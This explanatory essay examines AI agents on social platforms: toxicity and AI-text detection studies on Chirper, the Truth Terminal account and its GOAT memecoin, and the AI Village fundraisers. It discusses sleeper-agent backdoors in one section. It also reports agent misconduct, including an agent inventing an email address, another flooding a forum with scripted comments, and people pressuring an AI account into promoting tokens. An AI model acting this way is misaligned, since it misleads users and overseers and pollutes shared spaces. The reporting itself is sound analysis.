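Even that 15% may not all be contagion. Zhu and colleagues found that abusive comments resembled the posts above them slightly more when those posts were also abusive, and they take this as a sign of parroting. An agent with an aggressive persona might also be more likely to choose an aggressive post from its feed. A comment that quotes an insult to condemn it could also score as abusive, and *Are you in a Masquerade?* mentions agents that condemned toxic posts.

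Coppolillo and colleagues found that the more posts an agent had replied to, the more likely it was to have written a toxic reply, until this became practically certain at around 150. But they count an agent as exposed to a post only if it replied to that post, so every exposure is also another opportunity to write something toxic. An agent with a constant 3% chance of toxicity per reply, unaffected by what it read, would have a 99% chance of at least one toxic reply after 150. The rising curve is therefore not evidence that exposure changes agents. Their other comparison is more useful. After replying to similar numbers of posts, agents were more likely to have written a toxic reply if the posts were toxic. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' ratio but leaves the same question about which agents chose which posts.

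Abusive posts also got 0.7% more comments than others. Zhu and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant and raise the possibility that agents are drawn to abuse. Posts on Chirper averaged about 4.2 comments, so the difference amounts to about one extra comment for every 34 abusive posts.

A difference this small can be statistically significant because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. If the number of comments typically varies by about 3 from post to post, chance would make the averages of two groups of 100 posts differ by about 0.4, and a real difference of 0.03 would be too small to detect. With a million posts in each group, chance would account for a difference of only about 0.004, and 0.03 would be easy to detect. The test that Zhu and colleagues used compares rankings instead of averages, but large samples have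 the same effect on it. The result suggests that the difference isn't due to chance, but it is far too small to matter.

Individual categories varied more. Posts with profanity got 17% more comments than posts without it, while harassing posts got 15% fewer. A general attraction to abuse would not produce this pattern.

### Chain of Social Thought

Hashemi and Macy propose a remedy that adds only one sentence to the prompt, asking the agent to consider how its post could affect other people's emotions. They call it Chain of Social Thought, after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason before it answers.

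Hashemi and Macy tested the added sentence on 500 agents that had posted toxic content before, which they split into two equal groups with nearly the same average toxicity. They showed each agent one of its own toxic posts and asked whether it would be willing to share it again. The group that got the added sentence before the question was 43% less willing than the group that got only the question. Their introduction gives the figure as 42% and describes it as a potential reduction in harmful activity.

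The paper acknowledges that the experiment measured agents' stated willingness to share something and did not check their later posts. An agent that says it wouldn't share something might still write something just as bad when the software next asks it to post. The added sentence, which asks the model to think about other people's feelings, also hints that "no" is the expected answer.

They also don't give the share of willing agents in each group. A 43% drop could be from 90% to 51% or from 10% to under 6%, and these would mean very different things for a site. They didn't ask about harmless posts either, so the sentence might make agents more reluctant to share anything. A better test would add the sentence to the prompts of a random half of Chirper's agents for a month and compare what each half posted.

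### Telling agents' posts from human posts

Zhu and colleagues tested seven "zero-shot" detectors, which need no training on examples of human and AI text. Most rely on language models' tendency to choose probable words. A second model, the scorer, calculates how likely each word in a post was, given the words before it. After "good morning", for instance, "everyone" is more likely than "gravel". If the words are consistently likely, the detector counts the post as probably machine-written. A related method looks at each word's rank among the scorer's predictions, such as first, tenth or thousandth.

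Another detector, DetectGPT, has a small model change some of the words and then checks how much less likely the text has become. The drop is usually larger for machine-written text, because its original words were already close to the most likely choices.

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it rates a random AI post as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. On Chirper and Mastodon posts, the best method, average rank, scored 0.667, so it ordered the pair correctly about two times out of three. DetectGPT scored 0.415, and a method based on entropy (the scoring model's uncertainty about the next word) scored 0.370. Scores below 0.5 mean that these two methods usually rated the human post as more machine-like, and reversing the entropy method's ratings would have given 0.63.

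The researchers also report F1 scores, which combine the share of AI posts a detector catches with how often the posts it flags are really AI. The best score was 0.72, only slightly above the 0.667 a detector would get by labelling every post as AI, because their samples were half human and half AI.

Short posts are hard for detectors to classify because they contain little text, and over 99% of Chirper posts had fewer than 200 tokens. When Zhu and colleagues grouped posts by length, the weaker methods did better on longer posts, but all seven ended up around 0.6. The scorer may have contributed to the poor results, since it was a version of GPT-2 with only 1.5 billion parameters. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) uses scorers with about 7 billion. *CrisisFake* (2026) also describes social media as harder for detectors than the usual tests, and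 cites evidence that training a model on human posts makes its text much harder to detect.

Hashemi and Macy seem to have found the opposite. They ran about 100 Chirper posts a day through Sapling, a commercial detector that estimates the probability that a text is AI-written, and the average estimate rose over the year. (They give the total as 383,000 posts, but 100 a day for their thirteen months would be about 38,000.) They conclude that the agents' text became easier to distinguish from human text.

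Both results can be true, because detection can improve steadily over a period and still be poor overall. Zhu and colleagues measured how well their detectors did on posts from the whole period combined, while Hashemi and Macy measured a trend. If a detector's AUROC against the same human posts rose from 0.55 in the first half of a year to 0.75 in the second, its AUROC for the whole year would be 0.65, assuming equal numbers of posts in each half.

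They also used different detectors. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) explains that detectors trained on labelled examples can do very well on text from familiar models but may do much worse on text from new ones, while zero-shot methods are likely to generalise better. If Sapling's detector had learned the style of some of Chirper's models, it could do well where a GPT-2 scorer failed. A rising average for AI posts also doesn't measure false alarms. Hashemi and Macy checked Sapling on 100,000 human posts, but these came from a dataset published in 2017 and weren't matched to Chirper's subjects or dates.

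They suggest that the agents' style became more distinctive because the agents reinforced each other's style. The change of models is at least as plausible an explanation, because some models' posts may be easier to detect than others'. The agents' prompts also included their own old posts, so each agent could have reinforced its own habits without influence from its peers. Comparing posts by a single model over time would rule out the change of models as the explanation. Coppolillo and colleagues' figures show that there are records of which model wrote which posts.

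Whole accounts seem to be easier to identify than single posts. *Are you in a Masquerade?* tested two older bot detectors that use profile information and individual posts. Their F1 scores, 0.76 and 0.85 on traditional bots, fell by only 0.05 and 0.03 on Chirper's agents. Posts from the same Chirper account also resembled each other more than posts from the same human account, with an average similarity of 0.45 against 0.32. A platform can use that repetition because it has every post an account has made, but a detector that looks at one post at a time can't.

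## Truth Terminal and the memecoin it promoted

Unlike Chirper's agents, which wrote mostly for each other, Truth Terminal was a single AI account on X that wrote for people. In October 2024, a stranger turned one of its jokes into a memecoin called GOAT, a cryptocurrency token whose price depended almost entirely on attention. Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT, and its posts led some people to buy it. The coin's market capitalisation (the latest price times the number of tokens) later peaked at about $1.3 billion. The account's creator, the New Zealand developer Andy Ayrey, chose among its drafts and controlled its money, so it isn't obvious how much of this an AI did, though some people called the account the first AI millionaire.

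### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Truth Terminal grew out of an earlier project. After Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, Ayrey started talking to it. According to Blake Dodge's 2025 profile of him for Pirate Wires, he would raise a subject such as consciousness or disappearing into the void and gently push the model to go further, and its replies grew stranger as he did. To free up his evenings, he wrote a script that had two copies of the model talk to each other instead.

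The script fed each copy's output to the other, so a conversation could continue without Ayrey. His prompts had primed one copy with ideas about self-awareness. The other simulated a computer that takes typed commands, then a popular way to get models to drop their usual assistant manner. Ayrey gave the copies a safeword and told them he would step in if things became dangerous, but he never stepped in. On 19 March he began publishing the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms.

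Ayrey only prompted these two models, although Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* describes them as having been fed posts from 4chan and Reddit, which makes it sound as if he had retrained them. Fine-tuning (retraining a model on extra text) changes the model itself, while a prompt changes only its input. The Claude in the Backrooms was the same one that Anthropic's other customers used.

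Even so, about a third of the 9,000 conversations turned to ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, show how this can happen. Shanahan held two long conversations with Claude 3 Opus in a similar style. He used the word "mindfire" in one of his opening prompts, and Claude kept using it. He asked Claude to embody Maitreya, the future Buddha, and it went on calling itself Claude-Maitreya. When he stopped writing "whispers" as a stage direction, Claude stopped too. Shanahan and Singler trace the religious vocabulary to Claude's training text and attribute the direction of the conversations largely to Shanahan.

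No human steered the Backrooms from message to message, but each copy of Claude could encourage the other as Shanahan had encouraged Claude. Anthropic later reported that two copies of Claude talking to each other tend to drift into rapturous discussion of spiritual bliss, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* tries to explain. The model and its prompts are therefore enough to explain the mystical talk in the Backrooms.

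One conversation combined this with "goatse", a notorious shock photograph from the early web of a man stretching open his anus. The two copies wrote scripture, the Goatse Gospels, in which contemplating the picture brings insight into the nature of existence. Ayrey and his friends on X made it a running joke. He also wrote a paper about it with Claude Opus, "The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism", which presents it as a religion made by language models. Ayrey had picked the models' joke out of thousands of their conversations.

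### How Ayrey made Truth Terminal

Ayrey next wanted an AI version of himself that could talk to Claude for him, so he fine-tuned Llama 70B, a model Meta lets anyone download, on his own conversations with Claude. Dodge reports that an error in Ayrey's code oversampled the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse, such as a request for goatse memes featuring the Minions. These moments ended up as most of the training data. Ayrey had hoped for a curious, reflective copy of himself, but he got what Dodge calls the attention-seeking teenage version.

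Accounts of Truth Terminal's training data differ. In one common version, it was about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus Ayrey's paper. Ayrey told the Collective Intelligence Project that it was "maybe 500 megabytes", which is roughly 500 million characters. The two figures probably don't describe the same data, since each conversation would then be about as long as two novels. In every version, the data came out of Ayrey's work with Claude, and Shanahan and Singler specify that it included allusions to goatse.

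Some sources say the model was Llama 3.1. The earliest posts can't have come from that model, because Truth Terminal first posted on 17 June 2024 and Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July. (Dodge dates the account's launch to July, which is also too late.) The original model was more likely Llama 3, released in April. If Ayrey moved to 3.1 later, the June and October posts came from different models, and a change in the account's behaviour between them could be due to the switch.

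### From the model to the timeline

The fine-tuned model worked in a simulated terminal, much like the one in the Backrooms. To post, it wrote the command "twitter post" followed by text in quotation marks, and software sent the text to X. In the model's instructions, Ayrey warned it that it sometimes got stuck on one train of thought and told it always to return to Twitter. The account's persistence therefore came at least partly from these instructions.

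The model could also read some of its own earlier posts and conversations, and a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and private messages, so a subject that came up once could easily come up again.

Ayrey had a lot of influence over which text came out. He told the Collective Intelligence Project that he selects branches of the output, has the model continue from the important parts, and can "navigate my way down into branches of novelty". The output branches because the software chooses each next word partly at random, so the same model can continue the same text in many ways. If Ayrey generates three continuations, picks one to continue from, and does this five times, he ends up with one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible texts. The model wrote every word, but Ayrey chose which text people would read, and anything the model later rereads will also reflect his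 taste.

The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, relays another description from Ayrey, which suggests looser control. It says the account could post freely, except that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. In July, Ayrey had written that there was no unsupervised posting yet. He may have relaxed his control by October, or he may have been describing the same arrangement in two ways.

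### Was the joke a hidden trigger?

For its first few weeks on X, Truth Terminal posted general musings and light jokes, and it didn't mention goatse until early July.

- 5 July, 6:20 am: the account announced that it was switching its main source of information from X to /x/, the paranormal board of 4chan.
- 5 July, 11:52 pm: it used the words "shit" and "goat" for the first time.
- 8 July, 12:06 am: a user asked it a question that contained the phrase "deep shitposts".
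- 8 July, 3:15 am: it replied with its first mention of goatse, and from then on it described spreading the "Goatse Singularity" as its purpose.

One popular reading is that Truth Terminal was a "sleeper agent", AI safety researchers' term for a model that behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger, then behaves very differently. Researchers have deliberately trained such models to test whether safety training removes the hidden behaviour. On this reading, something to do with 4chan triggered obsessive behaviour that had been dormant since training.

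The simpler explanation is that the joke was in the training data and was bound to come up. Ayrey's account strongly supports this. He told Dodge that the model already had "a penchant for the goatse gospels" when he first turned it on, before he gave it an X account, so the interest wasn't dormant.

The silence on X is also weak evidence. If the model posted ten times a day and mentioned goatse in one post out of a hundred, the chance of no mention in 21 days, or 210 posts, would be 0.99 to the power of 210, which is about 12%. The chance would be higher if Ayrey was skipping the cruder drafts while the account was building an audience.

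It is also unclear what the trigger would have been. The announcement about 4chan is only a sentence the model produced, and nobody has confirmed that the model could read the site. The question about shitposts came three days later. Once the word "goatse" had appeared, the model could read it in its own posts and the replies to them, which is enough to explain why it kept returning to the subject. Whoever has the original model could test the sleeper reading by running the model many times with and without the suspected trigger. Until someone does, the training data explains the facts with fewer assumptions.

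### Andreessen's $50,000

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen started following Truth Terminal when it had a few dozen followers. After Ayrey posted an image of the model's plans for spending $5 million, Andreessen tweeted on 8 July that Truth Terminal should be free. He then negotiated with it in public. The account posted requests for money for a new processor, further tuning and "financial security", and its plans included a film about the Goatse Singularity and a cryptocurrency. On 9 July, Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address it had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

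Ayrey controlled that wallet. Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to a person, and that both men enjoyed playing along. So the grant is not a good example of an AI persuading an investor to give away $50,000. Andreessen later said on his podcast that he found the project hilarious.

In the three months after the grant, the account posted once about plans for a token called TRUTH, and Lazar notes that Ayrey hinted in August at doing something similar.

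### Three hours in October

On 10 October 2024, at 10:11 pm, Truth Terminal posted about a new species of goatse called Goatseus Maximus and said it would keep writing about it until it became real. (Some sources date the post to 11 October, presumably because of time zones.) An anonymous person then used Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token in minutes, to make one called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). At 11:17 pm, an X user told Truth Terminal about the token.

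At 1:16 am Ayrey publicly asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed the token. The account said yes at 1:28 am, a little over three hours after the original post. Lazar places the take-off at a slightly different moment, when a user offered to send the account some GOAT and it replied with a wallet address.

When Ayrey asked whether the model supported a token called Goatseus Maximus, almost any reply in character would have endorsed it. He had trained the model on goatse jokes, and it had just generated a promise to bring Goatseus Maximus into existence. It's unclear whether he chose the endorsement from several drafts. Ayrey wrote at the time that neither he nor the bot had created the token, and that the bot found it funny and had "bought in".

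### What GOAT was worth

GOAT started at a fraction of a cent. According to Protos, its market capitalisation passed $150 million by the following Monday and $225 million by Tuesday. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put it just under $300 million about a week after the endorsement. On 20 October the price reached $0.52, which made the roughly 1.93 million GOAT in the account's wallet worth a million dollars on paper.

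The price then plummeted, recovered to a high of $0.85 and stood at around $0.70 on 25 October. Dodge reports that the token's market value peaked at $1.3 billion, and by late November it had fallen to about $824 million. All these figures come from the token's first two months, during the boom, so they don't show what most buyers eventually got back.

A market capitalisation is the price of the latest trade multiplied by the number of tokens, including the great majority that nobody is selling. It isn't a sum of money that anyone has paid in or could take out. The same goes for the value of a wallet.

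Many memecoins trade through a pool, which holds some tokens and some money and sets the price automatically. In the most common design, the number of tokens multiplied by the amount of money stays the same after each trade, ignoring fees. If a pool holds 2 million tokens and $1 million, the price is $0.50 per token. With a billion tokens in existence, about as many as GOAT had, the market capitalisation is $500 million.

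Now someone sells the pool 1.93 million tokens, worth $965,000 at the quoted price of $0.50 each. The pool then has 3.93 million tokens, and to keep the product the same it can hold only about $509,000. The seller gets the other $491,000, about half the quoted value. The price drops to 13 cents, so a sale that raised less than half a million dollars reduces the token's market capitalisation by $370 million, to $130 million.

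The loss would be smaller in a deeper pool, and other traders might buy. Lazar thought that by 25 October enough people were trading GOAT for the account to sell a good part of its holdings without moving the price. But everyone could watch this wallet, and seeing a memecoin's mascot sell may be enough to drive buyers away.

Much of the wallet had also come as gifts, and its rise from $50,000 to a million dollars was not the result of trading. Strangers sent Truth Terminal their own tokens, hoping it would mention the tokens, and each gift added to the quoted total whether or not anybody would pay for it.

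### Did the account move the market?

The account's posts contributed to GOAT's rise. The token took its name and appeal from them, and its price rose sharply after the account endorsed it. On 21 October the account briefly endorsed another token, RUSSELL, whose price rose 30% within hours.

It's harder to say how much difference an endorsement made. GOAT swung by more than 30% several times that month, so one such rise in RUSSELL could be partly luck. People were creating an estimated 50,000 tokens a day on Pump.fun, and thousands of them referred to Truth Terminal, but almost all of those stayed small. Looking only at GOAT could exaggerate the account's influence, because GOAT was a rare success. A fairer test would compare every token the account endorsed with similar ones it ignored.

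Lazar reports that the token's price crashed after 20 October because somebody noticed a spelling mistake in a post and wrongly concluded that a human had written it. If he is right about the cause, buyers were paying partly for the idea that an AI was behind the joke. That idea could move the price whether or not the AI was acting independently.

Strangers could also use the account to move prices for their own ends. According to Dodge, it once tweeted about a token because another account had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. People with a token to sell were manipulating the AI, so it is wrong to read the episode as market manipulation by an AI. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce how much the account dealt with crypto users.

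### The case for a human performance

Protos gives the most skeptical account, calling the episode a "fake news story". Ayrey owned the account, could change its code and could shut it down at any moment. Neither he nor the bot created GOAT. In Protos's view, he was managing a character, and traders fooled themselves into thinking a machine had made a fortune.

Protos is right about the money and the responsibility. Ayrey owned the assets, so he had legal duties over what the account promoted. He also had a financial interest, as Lazar reports that he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth more than $800,000 on 25 October. That doesn't mean he set out to profit, but he was choosing what the account said while holding that stake. IQ.wiki (2024) says he planned to publish a roadmap, a research paper and an artist statement, partly to discourage excessive speculation.

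The weaker part of the argument is the step from control to authorship. Ayrey's power to switch the account off doesn't show that he wrote its posts, any more than owning a newspaper shows that someone writes its columns. The wording came from a model that he had made by accident and often couldn't predict, so if the account was his performance, it was at least an unusual one.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. "Intelligence autonomy" is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following a fixed program. "Execution autonomy", which blockchains offer, means that no administrator can simply stop the system. Truth Terminal had some intelligence autonomy but practically no execution autonomy, so there was some truth in calling it either autonomous or a puppet.

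Outsiders couldn't check how Ayrey used his control. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) lists Truth Terminal among the public agents whose host, the party running the software, can override them, impersonate them or release only selected outputs. The researchers consider an agent autonomous in name only if its host can do this. They propose attaching a cryptographic proof to each output, such as a notarised record of the encrypted exchange with the company that runs the model. Anyone could then verify that the text came from the declared model with the declared set-up.

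Such a proof would have answered the concerns of the traders who panicked over a spelling mistake, but not those of Protos. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can still withhold outputs, which is what choosing among branches involves. If Ayrey had generated ten replies to his question about GOAT and posted the only enthusiastic one, that reply's proof would still have been valid.

### An economy of agents

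Lazar accepts that Truth Terminal wasn't acting on its own. He describes Ayrey as the agent's agent, who carried out transactions after consulting it. He is interested in how several automated systems set each other off. Swarms of bots on X were already looking for popular memes and promoting tokens based on them. Another AI account, Fi, had an earlier token that failed to take off. Fi then had an exchange with Truth Terminal shortly before GOAT took off. Lazar expects more of these chain reactions as agents enter institutions designed for people, and he compares them to the flash crashes that followed the arrival of high-speed trading programs.

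The crypto analytics firm Arkham (2024) concluded that Truth Terminal's story could mark the start of an "Agentic Economy", in which agents with their own wallets would hire freelancers and pay for their own servers. They would not have to pass the identity checks that keep software from opening a bank account.

Truth Terminal could post a wallet address but couldn't send a payment. Many people tried to trick it into transferring funds to them, which Lazar points out was pointless because it could act only through Ayrey. It hired nobody, and its income came from gifts. The 2026 survey adds that software could already use ordinary financial systems, and that an agent with a wallet still depends on the people who can turn off its servers.

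Lazar's narrower claim holds up better. It applies even if no single agent is independent, as long as automated accounts react to each other faster than people can follow, and the bots on X were doing that in 2024. How much they contributed to GOAT's rise is uncertain, because nobody has separated purchases by trading bots from purchases by people who thought the joke was funny. GOAT could have risen in much the same way with only the human buyers.

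### Fartcoin, imitators and a foundation

Fartcoin, which was also inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, grew larger than GOAT, reaching a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey sold the account's Fartcoin privately that month, on the condition that the buyer held the tokens responsibly. A private sale is one way to avoid the fall in the public price that selling into a pool causes, since the two sides agree on a price between themselves.

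The attention made Ayrey a target. At the end of October 2024, a hacker took over his own X account and made thousands of dollars by using it to promote other tokens.

Imitators appeared almost at once. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024) describes Zerebro, an AI system that borrowed the theme of the Infinite Backrooms and cited GOAT as evidence that AI-written stories can have economic effects. Other developers built AI accounts specifically to promote tokens, just as people later launched tokens around Moltbook. Traders' suspicions about Truth Terminal proved true of some of these projects. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise a token.

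Ayrey also tried to give Truth Terminal its own legal standing. In January 2025 he announced a foundation to hold its wallets and intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes the foundation as a short-term step toward making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Dodge explains that the foundation lets the AI enter contracts with the help of human custodians.

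Unlike a language model, a foundation can legally own property and sign contracts. The arrangement puts an organisation between Ayrey and the money, and may bind the custodians to spend it on the project. The model has only the power that the custodians choose to exercise for it. Lazar had already raised harder questions about going further, such as whether somebody could sue an AI agent with its own funds for defamation.

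By the time of Dodge's profile, the account had about a quarter of a million followers. Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, was having the model talk with specialists in AI consciousness and child development, hoping to teach it kinder habits. He was still keeping some of its output off X. In these conversations, the model repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money.

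## The AI Village's charity fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, AI Digest told four AI agents to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised $1,984 in just over five weeks. A year later, AI Digest gave much stronger models the same task, and they raised $510. Much besides the models had changed in between, so the lower total doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models were worse at fundraising.

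These agents had more freedom than Truth Terminal, whose creator chose among its drafts and held tokens that it promoted. In 2025 the agents posted what they wrote. Donations went to the charities through fundraising websites, so nobody at AI Digest had a financial stake in the total.

### Four computers and an open chat

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal and streaming it all. AI Digest tried his idea with four agents and one shared goal. Each agent had its own computer with internet access, and all four used a group chat that viewers could join. According to Tekofsky, they ran for about two hours a day for 30 days between 2 April and 9 May.

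The first four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. AI Digest swapped in newer models as companies released them. GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on the 12th day, o3 replaced o1 on the 13th, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 23rd. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part from beginning to end.

A week in, Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* described the agents as running autonomously but with regular input from humans in the chat. One viewer made the useful suggestion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate a profile picture for its Twitter account, and it did. Others had agents making arcade games, watching cat videos or teaching maths in Spanish. AI Digest introduced chat moderation earlier than planned, after visitors prompted an attempt to create an OnlyFans page. The agents also spent so much time on planning documents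 and progress trackers that staff had to urge them to do something else.

### What the agents did in public

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the public campaigning. The agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to young children, and Claude set up a donation page for it on the fundraising site JustGiving. Claude then opened a Twitter account that gained hundreds of followers. It also held a public question session, sent a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their money and careers to do as much good as possible. A second JustGiving page collected donations for Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive drugs during the malaria season.

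The campaign's last appeal on that forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, is fluent but contains a careless error. It puts the cost of vitamin A at about $1 per child per year, but then gives the number of children $100 can protect as about 67 instead of 100. The 67 seems to be $100 divided by $1.50, the post's price for a course of malaria drugs. The error understated what a donation could do, so it doesn't suggest a scam, but a donor who checked the arithmetic might have doubted the rest of the post.

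The other agents contributed less. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for no reason that AI Digest could find, once for 12 hours just as the day's session began. GPT-4.1 stayed active but got in the others' way, and the staff eventually prompted it to pause again. o3 made images but struggled to share them. After every agent had trouble with shared documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro shared a banner image with the others by uploading it to the file-sharing service LimeWire.

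AI Digest's *o1*, a profile that another model wrote from the Village's records, describes o1's six days of failed attempts to email a single press release with an attachment. o1 would correct the recipient and lose the subject line, or open the window for inserting photos instead of the one for attaching files.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could operate Gmail, but it tried to thank the donors without checking whether it had any way of reaching them. It reasoned that thank-you messages encourage people to give again, wrote the whole message, and then made up an address because it didn't have one. A human had to point out that the address wasn't real and that no amount of debugging would deliver the email.

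### How websites kept agents out

The agents divided the social media platforms among themselves, and o1 got Reddit. It tried to earn "karma", the points that users award each other, so it could later post in the relevant forums. One of its comments took five attempts and began "I am o1". Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before the plan got any further. The tests on Chirper's posts found that AI text is hard to identify, but a platform doesn't need to analyze the text of an account that introduces itself as a language model.

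When o1 tried to log in to Twitter, the site flagged the login as suspicious and asked for confirmation by text message or backup code, and o1 got no further.

Some of the barriers worked because the agents respected them. The Claude models refused to tick boxes labelled "I am not a robot". Ticking a box is easy, but it would have been a lie, and by refusing, the models lost access to whatever the box protected. Using the sum raised to measure capability therefore penalizes these models for honesty.

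Later projects had similar trouble. According to AI Digest's timeline of the Village, whose summaries are also machine-written, Gemini 2.5 Pro accidentally tweeted its own password in June 2025 while looking for technical support, and Twitter suspended its account. In September, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software) delayed the agents' search for volunteers for an experiment. In October, the agents were blocked on Reddit again and turned to email. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to post on the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong and learned that its writing didn't look human.

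### $8.27 an hour

By the last day, Helen Keller International had received $1,481 from 17 supporters and Malaria Consortium $503 from nine. The agents had hoped to raise $3,500 for each charity and reached 28% of the combined target.

Four agents working two hours a day for 30 days makes 240 agent-hours, so $1,984 comes to $8.27 per agent-hour. AI Digest's timeline lists 66 hours for this goal instead of 60, apparently counting the length of the sessions rather than the agents' combined hours. With four agents working 66 hours each, the rate would be $7.52. Both rates count the time GPT-4o was inactive as working time.

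Neither rate accounts for costs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) puts the Village's cost at about $50,000 a year, or roughly $5,200 for the 38 days the fundraiser spanned. On that estimate, the fundraiser cost more than two and a half times what it raised, not counting staff time or viewers' help. But a review of 2025 on the AI Village blog describes the project as a way to learn how agents behave when they have a computer and an open-ended goal. Some people value that much more than the donations. *My pitch for the AI Village* describes its author's decision to give the Village itself $100,000, about 50 times what the agents had raised for charity.

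The hourly rate is also calculated as if the agents had raised every dollar, but much of the money came from people who were already watching. The first week brought in $257, according to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*. In its saved notes from mid-April, o1 recorded a total of $400 and a possible matching donation of up to $60 from somebody called ConvincingLark. Nearly 80% of the final sum therefore arrived in the last three and a half weeks, but the published accounts don't link it to any particular post or event. The AI Village blog credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with most of the money, which is a reasonable guess given how much of the promotion it did. However, both donation pages had "claude-sonnet" in their addresses, so the page a donor used doesn't show which agent, if any, persuaded them.

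*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* also lists the human role in the AI Village as "setup-only". That is roughly true of the later Village but not of the first fundraiser, when strangers offered the agents suggestions every day and staff pulled the agents away from their spreadsheets.

### A second campaign with stronger models

For the Village's first anniversary in April 2026, the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). The main team was Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined towards the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum in which it introduced itself as one of a group of AI agents.

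| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 (17 and 9) | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |
| Group chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
| Unsolicited messages to people | Allowed | Needed staff approval |
| Main audience for promotion | People | Other AI agents |

The newer agents produced far more than those of a year earlier, when o1 could not send an email with an attachment. AI Digest's page on the campaign, also machine-written, lists a 29-page website, two YouTube videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies, guides to getting an employer to match a donation, and a poem that would unlock when the total reached $500.

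Money came in slowly. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported $65 from two donors on day 367 of the Village, the day after its anniversary. By day 378 the total was $300, and the agents had been celebrating because they thought the 2025 campaign had raised only $232, a number they had taken from one agent's page. When Binksmith told them the real total, which was more than eight times as much as they had thought, they published a correction titled *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). They might have campaigned differently if they had known from the start, but they raised only about $200 more after finding out.

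The 2026 campaign had less human help than the first one, but people still helped even though the chat was closed to them. A supporter with the username Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. Minuteandone also noticed that links under the videos were cut off, suggested making a game, and objected that a page generating thank-you letters felt dishonest because the thanks didn't come from the agents. The agents made changes each time.

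### Campaigning to an audience of AIs

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents directed most of their promotion in 2026 at other AIs. They posted on sites built for agents, such as the blogging platform ClawPrint, the forum The Colony, and 4claw, which imitates 4chan.

Tekofsky connects this to the previous week, which the agents had spent talking to agents outside the Village, and they carried on in the same way. They also needed staff approval to approach people but could contact other AIs straight away. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) explains that the team had submitted several requests and was waiting for answers. In the meantime it was posting where it already had permission, which included X and the programmers' site DEV as well as the agent sites. A new tool for making these requests had a fault on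 its first day and lost everything the agents submitted.

ClawPrint, the extreme case, had 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments. One agent wrote 187,270 of the comments, and everyone else wrote the other 190. Tekofsky identifies the agent only as "Opus". It was probably Claude Opus 4.6, since Opus 4.7 arrived so late.

If Opus had commented for 66 hours, the length of the first fundraiser, it would have averaged about 47 comments a minute. It can't have done this by clicking around the site like a person. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* puts that model's pace in the Village at 80 computer actions an hour, and at that pace Opus would have needed to post about 35 comments with every action. It almost certainly wrote a program that posted them in bulk. Opus 4.6 had used scripts this way before. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* mentions a contest in which the model's scripts submitted its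 work seconds after the start. The same profile calls the model excellent at building high-output systems and poor at asking whether they serve the goal.

ClawPrint also shows how averages can make agent-only forums, including much larger ones such as Moltbook, look more active than most of their writers are. The average on ClawPrint is about 5,070 comments per writer, but it falls to about five when Opus is excluded.

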